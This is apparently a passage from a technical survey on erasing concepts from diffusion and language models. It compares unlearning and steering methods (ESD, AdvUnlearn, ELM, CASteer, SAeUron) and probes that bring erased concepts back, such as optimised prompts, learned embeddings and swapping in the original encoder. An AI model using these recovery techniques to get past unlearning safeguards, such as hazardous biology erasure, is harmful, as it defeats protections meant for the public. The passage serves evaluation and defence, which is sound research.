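*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds adversarial training to ESD in a method called AdvUnlearn. Before each weight update, an inner loop searches for an input that makes the edited model behave as the original did for the target concept's name, such as "Van Gogh". The update then applies the ESD loss to that input instead of the name. The first version made ordinary pictures worse. When the target was nudity, FID rose from 18.2 under plain ESD to 26.5. Zhang and colleagues then added a second loss that keeps the model's predictions close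 to the original's on 243 harmless prompts, such as "a photo of" some object. This reduced FID to 19.9, but the model lost most of the robustness it had gained.

Training the text encoder instead of the U-Net improved robustness well beyond that of the first version, with an FID of 19.3. When the target was Van Gogh's style, FID was 17.0, close to the original model's 16.7 and better than ESD's 18.7. The edited encoder can also replace the text encoder in other models built on Stable Diffusion, though it works less well in those that differ more from the original.

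That convenience has a drawback when the weights are public. If only the encoder has changed, the U-Net can still produce images in Van Gogh's style, and anyone who has the original encoder can put it back. AdvUnlearn is better suited to a hosted service, whose users cannot swap the encoder. It is also slow. With 30 search steps, each update takes about 79 seconds on one graphics card, so the full 1,000 updates take nearly 22 hours. Yin and colleagues reduced the time for robust erasure to about four minutes by guiding the search with similarity as measured by the text encoder.

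Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, object to training one model against an ever longer series of attacks while also trying to preserve its other abilities. They use two stages instead. In the first, they alternate between erasing the concept and searching for inputs that bring it back, recording every input they find. They then discard this model. In the second, they fine-tune the original model once, towards a harmless anchor concept and away from all the recorded inputs. Their first-stage search covers the continuous space of embeddings, which contains far more points than there are combinations of real words. When *BARRIER* (2026) tested AdvUnlearn and STEREO with this kind of search, the concept returned 66% of the time with AdvUnlearn and 4% of the time with STEREO.

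More robust erasure still tends to do more damage to other concepts. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* found that STEREO, which uses adversarial training, preserved other concepts much less well than methods without it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, trace part of the problem to erasing a single word. That word may lie far from the centre of the concept it stands for, so related words survive. Their method looks for a vector nearer the centre and puts it into ESD's formula, which is otherwise unchanged after three years.

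### The same target for text

Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who had worked on ESD and UCE, helped bring ESD's formula to language models. With two colleagues, they introduced Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht et al., 2024; NeurIPS 2025), which credits ESD as its inspiration.

ELM treats the language model as a classifier of its own text. If a passage is more probable after a prefix announcing an expert in biology than after one announcing a novice, the model in effect classifies the passage as expert knowledge. During training, a frozen copy reads each passage with the expert prefix, with the novice prefix and with neither. For every next token $w$ the target is

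$$P_{\text{target}}(w) \propto P(w)\left(\frac{P(w|\text{novice})}{P(w|\text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The novice prefix gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the expert prefix gives them 0.9 and 0.1. At strength 1, the first token scores 0.6 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.2 and the second scores 0.4 × 0.7/0.1 = 2.8. After rescaling, the first token's probability falls from 0.6 to about 0.07, and the second's rises from 0.4 to about 0.93.

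Three losses train the edited model:

- The erasing loss makes it match this target on passages about the unwanted topic. For biology, Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages of up to 700 characters.
- The retaining loss makes it match the original model on unrelated passages.
- The fluency loss covers what the model writes when someone asks about the topic. The frozen copy writes continuations under the target distribution, after a stock sentence that proposes a change of subject, and the edited model trains on them.

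Each loss has a separate effect. On Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, removing the erasing loss kept the WMDP-Bio score at 64.8%, essentially the same as the original model's. Without the retaining loss, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to 23.6%, no better than guessing. Without the fluency loss, the model lost as much biology knowledge as with the full method, but its text on the subject was gibberish.

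ELM trains small LoRA matrices in a few early layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. Training all the weights in those layers instead lowered the WMDP-Bio score further, from 29.7% to 25.4%, but also lowered the MMLU score by another 11 points.

Gandikota and colleagues settled on a strength of 500, where the formula behaves quite differently from the example. If the novice-to-expert ratio is 5% higher for one token than for another, the formula boosts the first relative to the second by a factor of $1.05^{500}$, about 39 billion. Taken literally, the target puts nearly all the probability on whichever token has the highest ratio, however improbable that token was originally. Dividing by a small probability favoured nonsensical tokens in guided text too, and this may be why small models need the fluency loss. The larger Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3-70B stayed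 fluent without it, which Gandikota and colleagues attribute to more precise internal classifiers.

They compare ELM with two methods that interfere with a model's activations without setting a target for the words it produces. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) picks a random direction before training. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how training then pushes activations on unwanted text towards a fixed multiple of that direction and keeps activations on other text near their original values. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) covers a variant that scales the multiple to the size of the original activations. The other method, RepNoise, trains activations on harmful text to resemble random noise.

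Reverse perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the edited model's text about the erased topic. A lower score usually means more fluent text.

| Model | Method | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | RepNoise | 29.7 | 53.3 | 25.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
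| Llama3-8B | None | 71.2 | 62.1 | 9.1 |
| Llama3-8B | RMU | 49.4 | 40.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama3-8B | RepNoise | 54.7 | 54.2 | 4.9 |
| Llama3-8B | ELM | 33.3 | 57.2 | 4.5 |

On Llama3-8B, ELM lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 71.2% to 33.3% and the MMLU score by about 5 points. Assuming that every answer was either recalled or guessed at random from the four options, the model recalled about 62% of the WMDP-Bio answers before the edit and 11% after. RMU did much worse on both tests, but on Zephyr-7B it scored almost the same as ELM, and the main difference was that RMU's text about biology was far less fluent. Some of ELM's lead on Llama3-8B may come from tuning, because Gandikota and colleagues had to tune RMU themselves for that model, whereas for Zephyr-7B they used the version that RMU's developers had released.

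ELM's fluency advantage does not extend to Llama3-8B either, where both rivals score about the same. All three score better than the unedited model, which suggests that something other than good writing can improve the score. Predictable, repetitive text, for example, would also score well.

ELM remained effective on larger models. It lowered Llama3-70B's score on WMDP-Bio from 82.4% to 33.7%, while the model's MMLU score fell only 2.5 points. ELM did less well at erasing knowledge of Harry Potter, a fictional world and so closer to the characters that image researchers erase. It lowered a Llama 2 chat model's score on Harry Potter questions from 66.4% to 38.3%, though RMU lowered it only to 51.0% and an earlier method designed for the books only to 58.6%.

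It is unclear whether any of this removes the concept from the weights. Gandikota and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the model's activations, and after ELM these did little better than chance at every layer, which suggests removal. But the fluency loss explicitly trains the model to change the subject, which is avoidance, and further training on the original passages restored part of the biology score. Gandikota and colleagues also acknowledge that ELM weakens closely related knowledge, that the model's text can be fluent without making much sense, and that changes to one concept may spread to related ones.

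### Editing matrices in a language model

UCE has no such descendant. It instead generalises MEMIT, an earlier method for editing facts in language models. According to Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, solving for the change in the matrix rather than the new matrix gives MEMIT's update.

MEMIT and its predecessor ROME edit the feed-forward layers, the parts of a language model that process each token's activations separately. As *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) explains, both methods treat these layers as memories that associate keys with values. For example, the key might be the activation pattern for "the Eiffel Tower", and the value is what the layer adds in response, which makes "Paris" more likely later. ROME changes one such association, while MEMIT changes many at once by solving a least-squares problem and spreading the edits over several layers. A newer editor, AlphaEdit, allows only changes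 orthogonal to the knowledge it is meant to preserve, which amounts to a stricter form of UCE's preserve list.

UCE's algebra also applies to language models, but they have no equivalent of the matrices it edits. In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder's vector for a token stays the same in every layer of the U-Net and at every denoising step. The edited matrices receive only these vectors, so the edit cannot directly disturb how the model processes the image. In an ordinary language model, the key and value matrices process the user's words, the model's unfinished answer and all its intermediate results. Editing them to redirect Van Gogh would also change how the model processes what it has just written. There is also no single vector to redirect, because the activations for his name change from layer to layer and with the words that come before it.

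UCE is hard to apply to language models because they lack the text pathway it edits. Whether a model produces words or pictures matters little. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works on any architecture whose cross-attention uses the matrices it edits. A related method cannot be used on autoregressive image generators because it relies on denoising schedules.

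Editing facts is also a different task from erasing a concept. One edit might change the birthplace a model gives for Van Gogh, but knowledge of his style, or of virology, consists of a great many associations, and people can ask about each of them in many ways. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) nevertheless found that AlphaEdit and another editor, WISE, compare well with methods designed for unlearning, especially on knowledge from pretraining. It recommends editing towards a polite refusal, so a good result there shows that the model has stopped answering but is little evidence that the fact is gone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites evidence that facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT can still be read from the model's activations and come back when someone rephrases the question. This looks much like the leftover vectors that Gong and colleagues found after UCE, although the two kinds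 of edit change different parts of the model.

### Guidance on a model that no longer responds to the name

If erasure is incomplete, a developer might add negative guidance. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and found that the combination often helped little or did harm. They used DUO, which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures, to make four versions of different strengths. They then combined each version with either Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE, which moves the prompt's embedding away from those of listed unwanted words. The table gives the percentage of pictures that a classifier judged safe, on 150 prompts that tend to produce violent images.

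| Erasure | DUO alone | With Safe Latent Diffusion | With SAFREE | With SAFREE and a learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 60.7 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 74.0 |
| Strong | 75.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 93.3 |
| Weak | 61.3 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 94.7 |
| Weakest | 18.7 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 83.3 |

Guidance tripled the share of safe pictures in the bottom row, so "ineffective" is too strong a word there. Guidance added almost nothing to the strong version and made the strongest one worse. The pattern was less regular when nudity was the target, but SAFREE lowered the safe share of the strong version from 92.6% to 84.2%.

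Guidance by prompt relies on the model's prediction for the unwanted words pointing towards the unwanted content, and erasure changes that prediction. If ESD's training succeeded completely, it would conflict with this guidance more than DUO does. In the earlier example, naming Van Gogh in the prompt raised the original model's prediction by 0.1, but after ESD it lowers the prediction by 0.1. A negative prompt subtracts that change, so a negative prompt of "Van Gogh" would push the picture towards his style. Shin and colleagues did not test ESD, and a partly trained model would show less of this effect. With UCE, the same negative prompt would steer the picture away from "art" in general.

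Their remedy replaces the words in the negative prompt with an artificial embedding. They learn this embedding from pictures of the unwanted content, so that it makes the erased model produce such pictures. This takes about 15 minutes per model, and the last column of the table shows the results. The generated pictures also differ more from what the original model would have made. For the strong version, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The remedy works only because the content is still in the model, so an attacker who can supply embeddings could reach it the same way.

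The conflict affects any defence that relies on the edited model to detect the erased concept. The guidance methods that use the model's own predictions to estimate whether a concept is present would underestimate it after erasure. An outside classifier or guidance computed from an unedited copy of the model would avoid this problem, but only a hosted service could keep users from obtaining that copy. The same should hold for text. After ELM, the expert prefix no longer produces an expert's answer, so subtracting the prediction made with that prefix would do little to keep biology out of the output.

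## Do steering vectors work the same way in image and language models?

Negative guidance changes a model's predictions, and erasure changes its weights. A developer can also change the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, while the model runs. A steering vector is a direction in the space of those numbers along which a concept gets stronger or weaker.

To compute one, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man". They run the model on both, average a layer's activations over each set and subtract:

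$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

There are two common ways to remove the concept. One subtracts a fixed multiple of the vector from every activation, and the other projects the vector out:

$$h' = h - \alpha v \qquad\qquad h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is $v$ rescaled to length 1, and the dot product $\hat v \cdot h$ measures how far the activation $h$ extends in that direction. Suppose this measure averages 3 when the concept is present and 1 when it is absent. Subtracting 2 takes a typical activation with the concept from 3 to 1, the normal value without it, but also takes a typical activation without the concept from 1 to −1. Projection needs no choice of strength, but it sets both to 0, which isn't the normal value for a picture or text without the concept either.

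Steering vectors spread mainly from language models to image models. Language model researchers published several versions in 2023, and *SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) presents its method for adding art styles to pictures as an adaptation of that work. Some of the research began with image models. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier studies that found steering directions inside diffusion models.

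### One method for both

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, ran a single steering method on both kinds of model. They noticed that a concept changes the spread of activations as well as their average, whereas most earlier methods only shift the average. Their method, Activation Transport, treats each number in the activations separately. It collects a few hundred values from prompts with the concept and as many from prompts without it, sorts both lists, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fits a straight line through the pairs:

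$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta$$

In the example above, let the standard deviation be 1 with the concept and 0.5 without it. The line is then $T(a) = 0.5a - 0.5$. It sends the average of 3 to 1, just as subtracting 2 does. But it sends an unusually high value of 5 to 2, which is two standard deviations above the average without the concept. Subtracting 2 would send 5 to 3, which is four standard deviations above that average.

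The strength $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and mixes the old value with the new one, $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda T(a)$. At a strength of 0.5, the 5 would move to 3.5. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps one layer at a time, with the earlier maps already in place, because each change alters what the later layers receive. When removing a concept, they leave a value unchanged if it falls outside the range seen in examples containing that concept. Within that range, the map applies whether or not the concept is present, so an ordinary value of 1 would still move to 0.

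The table shows results on text. The first two rows give the percentage of continuations that a classifier judged toxic. The last two give accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. ITI-C is an earlier language model method that takes its steering direction from a trained classifier, and "mean shift" is Activation Transport without the change in spread.

| Test | Model | Unsteered | ITI-C | Mean shift | Transport |
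|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text (%) | Gemma2-2B | 4.17 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Toxic text (%) | Llama3-8B | 5.80 | 1.60 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | Gemma2-2B | 21.1 | 24.5 | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | Llama3-8B | 25.5 | 30.1 | 32.9 | 33.2 |

Steering works, but it lowers scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The straight-line map barely improves on the mean shift, so correcting the spread seems to matter little on these tests. The map's benefit is that its strength setting has a stable meaning. When Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma2-2B write about a chosen concept, transport worked best at a strength of about 1, where 87% of sentences contained the concept. The mean shift needed a strength of about 2.5, and ITI-C about 5.

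They also tested the method on the image generators SDXL and FLUX. To add a style such as cyberpunk or watercolour, they fitted the map on captions with and without style words. At full strength, a CLIP classifier recognised the style in about 95% of SDXL's pictures, up from about 12%, and the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. They tested removal with prompts such as one for a plate of food from which "a pink elephant is missing". Without steering, SDXL drew the elephant prominently. Transport at full strength suppressed such objects better than ITI-C, which succeeded only at strengths that destroyed the rest of the picture.

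One group ran the same operation on both image and language models with the same default setting, which is good evidence that it works on both. But Rodríguez and colleagues could not apply one language model method to images at all, and another produced noisy pictures.

### What a picture adds

In a diffusion model, the direction for "baroque" may differ between the first denoising step and the last. CASteer therefore stores a separate vector for every cross-attention layer and every denoising step. A model with 16 such layers and 50 steps would need 800 vectors. Gaintseva and colleagues built CASteer's vectors from 50 prompt pairs for a character such as Snoopy and 210 for an abstract concept.

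It is unclear how much the separate steps matter. Gaintseva and colleagues took vectors from a faster version of SDXL that draws a picture in a single step, and the vectors still steered the full model when applied at every step. Wu and Summa instead train a small module to adjust the activations mainly in the late steps, when texture and appearance are easiest to change.

Pictures also have locations. CASteer decides how much to subtract separately for each patch $k$ of the picture:

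$$h_k' = h_k - \beta\,\max(\hat v \cdot h_k,\, 0)\,\hat v$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is projection, except that patches with a negative dot product stay as they are. The default is $\beta = 2$, which turns a dot product of 3 into −3. This preserves the activation's length but reverses the concept instead of deleting it, much as ESD's training reverses the effect of an artist's name. The dot product was high on the patches that showed Snoopy in a picture of him, and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu and of a dog.

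CASteer responds to activations rather than to the name, so it removed Mickey Mouse from pictures of "a mouse from Disneyland", where two methods based on the name failed. It also worked well for removing styles. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in 95% of the original model's pictures and 25% of CASteer's, while GPT-4o's accuracy on other famous artists fell from 95% to 86%. UCE preserved the other artists' styles better, with 98% accuracy, but GPT-4o still recognised Van Gogh's style in 95% of its pictures.

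In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) found problems when they used the same vectors to add a concept. They wanted prompts such as "a photo of a CEO" to produce men and women equally often, so they picked a gender at random and added its vector. If the activations already pointed towards the other gender, the image could mix the two. Steering strong enough to overcome the model's bias could also override a prompt that specified "a male doctor".

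EquiSteer fixes both problems by checking whether a prompt is specific before steering. At the first denoising step, it compares the dot product in one layer with a threshold halfway between the averages for neutral and specific prompts. If the prompt is specific, it doesn't steer. Otherwise, it projects out the directions for both men and women, then adds the chosen one at the strength that specific prompts normally produce. This reduced the average imbalance by up to 87%.

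CASteer still has trouble telling similar concepts apart. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *RASteer* that CASteer's check responded to 65% of activations from concepts they wanted to keep and missed 21% of those from the target. Erasing Sonic the Hedgehog also turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. The vector for one cartoon character includes many features that cartoon characters share, so subtracting it removes those features from other characters too.

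To preserve other concepts, RASteer computes steering vectors for them and removes from the target's vector only a fraction of the part that lies in the space they span. Removing all of this shared part can weaken the erasure, because some of it also helps to draw the target. If $o$ is the squared length of the shared part when the target's vector is scaled to unit length, the fraction removed is $1 - o$.

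Suppose the one concept to keep has direction (1, 0) and the target is (0.6, 0.8). The shared part has length 0.6, so $o$ is 0.36 and RASteer removes 64% of the shared part, leaving (0.22, 0.8), or (0.26, 0.97) after rescaling to length 1. If the target is instead (0.8, 0.6), which is more similar to the concept to keep, $o$ is 0.64 and RASteer removes only 36%. The rescaled direction is then (0.65, 0.76), which still points largely towards the concept to keep. The protection is therefore weakest for the concepts most like the target, which need it most. Wu and colleagues list high overlap as a limitation.

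Their comparison on Stable Diffusion shows the adjustment's effect. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the concept named in the prompt. The first three columns of numbers are for erasing Snoopy, and the last three are for erasing Van Gogh.

| Method | Snoopy (erased) | Mickey | SpongeBob | Van Gogh (erased) | Picasso | Rembrandt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 96.2 |
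| UCE | 82.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 73.3 | 98.3 | 96.2 |
| SAeUron | 72.5 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 94.6 |
| CASteer | 35.0 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 33.3 | 96.7 | 91.7 |
| RASteer | 10.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 32.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |

RASteer beats CASteer in every column, though the two are almost level on Van Gogh himself. The test favours RASteer because the characters and artists that were supposed to stay unchanged were the ones it had been set up to protect. On everyday captions, which no list covers, RASteer's images still stayed closer to the original model's than CASteer's did, but by a smaller margin. Like UCE with its preserve list, RASteer depends on someone deciding in advance what to keep.

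### Steering with learned features

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), which did poorly in that table, finds its directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a few active features from a much larger set and then reconstructs the activation from them. In the layers *SAeUron* uses, a picture has 256 patches with 1,280 numbers each. The training does not specify which concepts to find. Language model researchers developed the technique to interpret text models, and Cywiński and Deja cite the removal of some biology knowledge from a language model as the closest earlier work to theirs.

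SAeUron scores each feature for a concept by taking the feature's share of all feature activity when the concept is present and subtracting its share when the concept is absent. A feature that accounts for 3% of the activity in pictures of horses and 0.5% in other pictures scores 2.5 percentage points. SAeUron needed to select only about two features per object on average. While the model generates an image, SAeUron checks where each selected feature is more active than usual. There, it multiplies the feature's activity by a negative number and by the feature's average activity on the concept. With a multiplier of −1 and an average of 1.5, an activity of 2 becomes −3. The autoencoder then turns the features back into an activation.

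Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. SAeUron removed the target style 97% of the time, and classifiers still recognised 99% of the other styles and 98% of the objects. ESD removed slightly more but kept only 81% of the other styles. SAeUron did worse on objects. It removed the target object 84% of the time and kept 90% of the other objects, but only 77% of the styles.

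Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that Van Gogh's style was still recognisable in 98.8% of pictures after they applied SAeUron to remove it, though they used default settings and a different version of Stable Diffusion. Cywiński and Deja also acknowledge that SAeUron does worse on concepts that were not in its autoencoder's training data. A vector from paired prompts avoids this problem because researchers compute it for the concept they want to target.

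Two later papers attribute SAeUron's difficulties to its features. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows that related concepts share features, so removing cartoon dogs also damages cartoon flowers. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations with few features, and sharing features between concepts helps it use fewer. The paper adds a training objective that makes activity patterns more similar for the same concept and less similar for different concepts. This addresses the same problem as RASteer, but during the autoencoder's training.

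*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic objection. Features are never negative while an autoencoder trains, but SAeUron sets them to negative values, often large ones. At a typical setting, 27.6% of the values in the steered activations fell outside the range the model normally produces. For an autoencoder trained on a fast version of SDXL, the figure was 83.7%. The later layers then received activations unlike any in their training, which degraded the pictures. An automated judge found visible damage in 57% of SAeUron's pictures, compared with 2% without steering.

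Their alternative uses the features only to find the concept. They mark every patch where one of its features is more active than average, widen the marked area by one patch, and overwrite each marked activation with one copied from a random unmarked patch of the same picture, so every activation still comes from the model itself. Damage fell from 57% to 16.3%. For birds it fell from 98% to 3.9%, but for dogs only from 56.9% to 52.9%. Human judges compared this method with SAEmnesia, a related method by some of the same researchers, and favored it over SAEmnesia in 95.5% of the cases where they had a preference. In most of the cases where they had no preference, they thought both pictures were bad.

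Patch replacement produced cleaner pictures but did not make erasure more robust. When Cassano and colleagues optimised prompts to recover erased objects, SAeUron's removal rate fell from 83.7% to 34.2%, and with patch replacement it fell from 84.6% to 28.3%. With SAEmnesia's features, the two approaches ended at similar rates, 57.5% and 56.2%. Cywiński and Deja had reported only a small drop for SAeUron in their own test. Replacement also needs patches without the erased concept to copy from. A picture of a horse has plenty, but Van Gogh's style covers the whole image, and Cassano and colleagues tested replacement on objects, not styles.

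### The evidence from language models

Research on language models had already raised similar doubts about sparse autoencoders. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a language model include a given concept in its answers. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0, so a model that only repeats the concept gets 0. Prompting steered the model best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

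Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench tested the features unfairly. It relied on labels written by another language model and used the same steering strength for every feature. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a strength for each feature. The features then worked almost as well as LoRA fine-tuning but less well than prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, so the result applies to concepts that the autoencoder learned well, which may not include the one a developer has to remove.

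AxBench also tests adding a concept, which may be harder or easier than removing one. Still, its result on prompting suggests that steering matters more for image generators, where prompting is a less effective alternative.

Studies that Cassano and colleagues cite also point to side effects in text. O'Brien and colleagues used features to make a language model refuse more often. The model became safer but did worse on unrelated tests, whichever features they changed. Mayne and colleagues could not express ordinary steering vectors in terms of features, partly because the vectors need negative amounts of some features, which an autoencoder can't represent. The same limit applies to SAeUron, which sets features to negative values that its autoencoder can't produce on its own.

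The advice to detect concepts inside a model but not intervene on them needs some adjustment for text. AxBench (Wu et al.) found sparse autoencoders uncompetitive at both detecting concepts and steering language models, although Cassano and colleagues cite it as showing that they detect well and steer badly. The best detector was the difference in means, which is the ordinary steering vector used for detection. These results suggest using this vector to detect a concept, then controlling the model some other way.

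A similar method already exists for text. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) computes directions for character traits such as sycophancy from contrasting instructions. It uses them to monitor a model and to flag training examples that would strengthen a trait, so developers can leave them out. Here too, a vector detects the target and a different intervention follows, although the target is a trait rather than a body of knowledge. An image model can replace a horse by copying in activations from a patch of sky. This has no obvious equivalent in text, because replacing one word's activation with another's changes the sentence. Once a detector responds, a language model has simpler options, such as declining to answer.

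Some language model methods also protect retained directions, at least in weight editing, where the fact editor AlphaEdit applies a strict version of what RASteer does to activations. RASteer's calculation would be easy to apply to language models, since it needs only a steering vector for each concept to keep. The difficulty is the number of concepts. A film studio can name the cartoon characters an image model should keep, but removing one dangerous topic from a language model should leave thousands of biology concepts intact, and an activation has only a few thousand dimensions. Once the retained directions span the whole space, the overlap $o$ is 1, RASteer removes nothing from the target's vector, and the method is the same as ordinary steering.

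## Can the right input bring an erased concept back?

Researchers usually check an erasure by typing the concept's name and looking at the pictures. A model that no longer draws a church on request may still draw one if given an unusual prompt, an unfinished picture or altered activations. None of these inputs changes the weights, so the returning concept must come from the edited model, the input or both.

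Lu and colleagues used several such inputs to test whether erasure methods achieve avoidance or removal. They use avoidance to mean that the prompt no longer steers the model to the concept. Removal means that the prompt still does, but the model has become unlikely to draw the concept and produces something close to it instead. The final version of the paper, published at NeurIPS 2025, defines removal more precisely as a fall in the probability that the model produces the concept even without a prompt.

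### Seven edits under the same probes

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five were UCE, STEREO, RECE (Gong and colleagues' repeated UCE-style edit), ESD-x (which changes the cross-attention weights), and ESD-u (which changes the U-Net's other weights). The other two, gradient ascent and task vectors, are blunter. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then subtracts an enlarged version of that change from the original weights.

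Four of the probes produce figures that are easy to compare:

- Textual inversion learns an artificial word embedding from 100 pictures of the concept. It needs the edited model's weights.
- An optimised prompt adds tokens that a search has found to bring the concept back. This also needs the weights.
- In completion, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model does the rest.
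- The noise probe adds extra random noise after every denoising step. Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures per prompt this way and kept the one that CLIP matched best to the concept.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives its accuracy on concepts that should have survived. The original model scores about 78%.

| Method | Name only | Textual inversion | Optimised prompt | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
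|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

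All seven methods appear to work when the prompt uses only the concept's name, but they differ under textual inversion. UCE, ESD-x and RECE edit only the cross-attention layers, and a new artificial word learned this way brings the concept back in most of their pictures. We'd expect this if the edit broke the link from the old word but left the model able to draw the object. ESD-u changes the rest of the U-Net and removes more of the concept. However, Lu and colleagues trained both versions of ESD for 200 steps instead of the original 1,000, and longer training might have made them harder to reverse.

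How well STEREO keeps a concept erased depends on the probe. It nearly always withstands textual inversion, but the concept returns in 21.2% of pictures when the original model does the first ten steps of generation, and in 3.2% when it does only the first five. RECE, by contrast, withstands learned embeddings much less well than optimised prompts. Testing with only one of these probes could have misled a developer about either method.

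The noise probe is the most interesting in principle because it uses the ordinary prompt and no pictures of the concept. But a standard sampler, with its normal amount of randomness, already brought the concept back in 16.9% of UCE's pictures, so the probe added only five points. For ESD-u it did more, raising the rate from 13.0% to 27.7%. Keeping the best of 24 pictures must also have helped. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that added noise gives the erased concept a probability above zero, but the measured rates are better evidence, because noise gives almost any picture some tiny probability, whatever the model has learned.

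Their inpainting probe hides the middle of a picture of the concept and has the edited model fill it in. The classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the results, whichever method had erased it. This is weak evidence that the concept came back, because the classifier was given the whole picture and the hidden square covers only 19% of it. CLIP scores for the hidden part alone are more useful, and they fell from 29.5 for the original model to 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task vector method and 22.7 for STEREO. The task vector model, which had withstood textual inversion, still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

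Lu and colleagues also tracked what the model generated in place of the concept as they strengthened each edit. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily away from the concept and often settled on one consistent substitute. With ESD, the images were more varied and resembled what the model generates without a prompt. This matches the distinction between removal and avoidance, but Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, as when UCE is configured to use one.

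Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence is strong for UCE and ESD-x, since several unrelated probes support this conclusion. The results for gradient ascent are harder to interpret. Textual inversion recovers the erased concept only 0.6% of the time, and general damage can't explain this, because the model still generates other concepts at about two-thirds of the original model's rate. Gradient ascent affected the erased concept specifically, but it could have either removed the concept or made the model avoid it very thoroughly.

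### Starting from a picture

The random noise a picture starts from is also an input. Some samplers are deterministic, so someone with the weights can run the denoising backwards from a photograph to a grid of noise, which is called inversion. Running the model forwards from that noise should roughly reproduce the photograph.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared this with prompts and learned embeddings. They erased ten everyday categories, such as cats and trucks, using ESD, UCE and Receler, which includes training against adversarial prompts. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found the erased object. For the unedited model with ordinary prompts, the figure was 96.1%.

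| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
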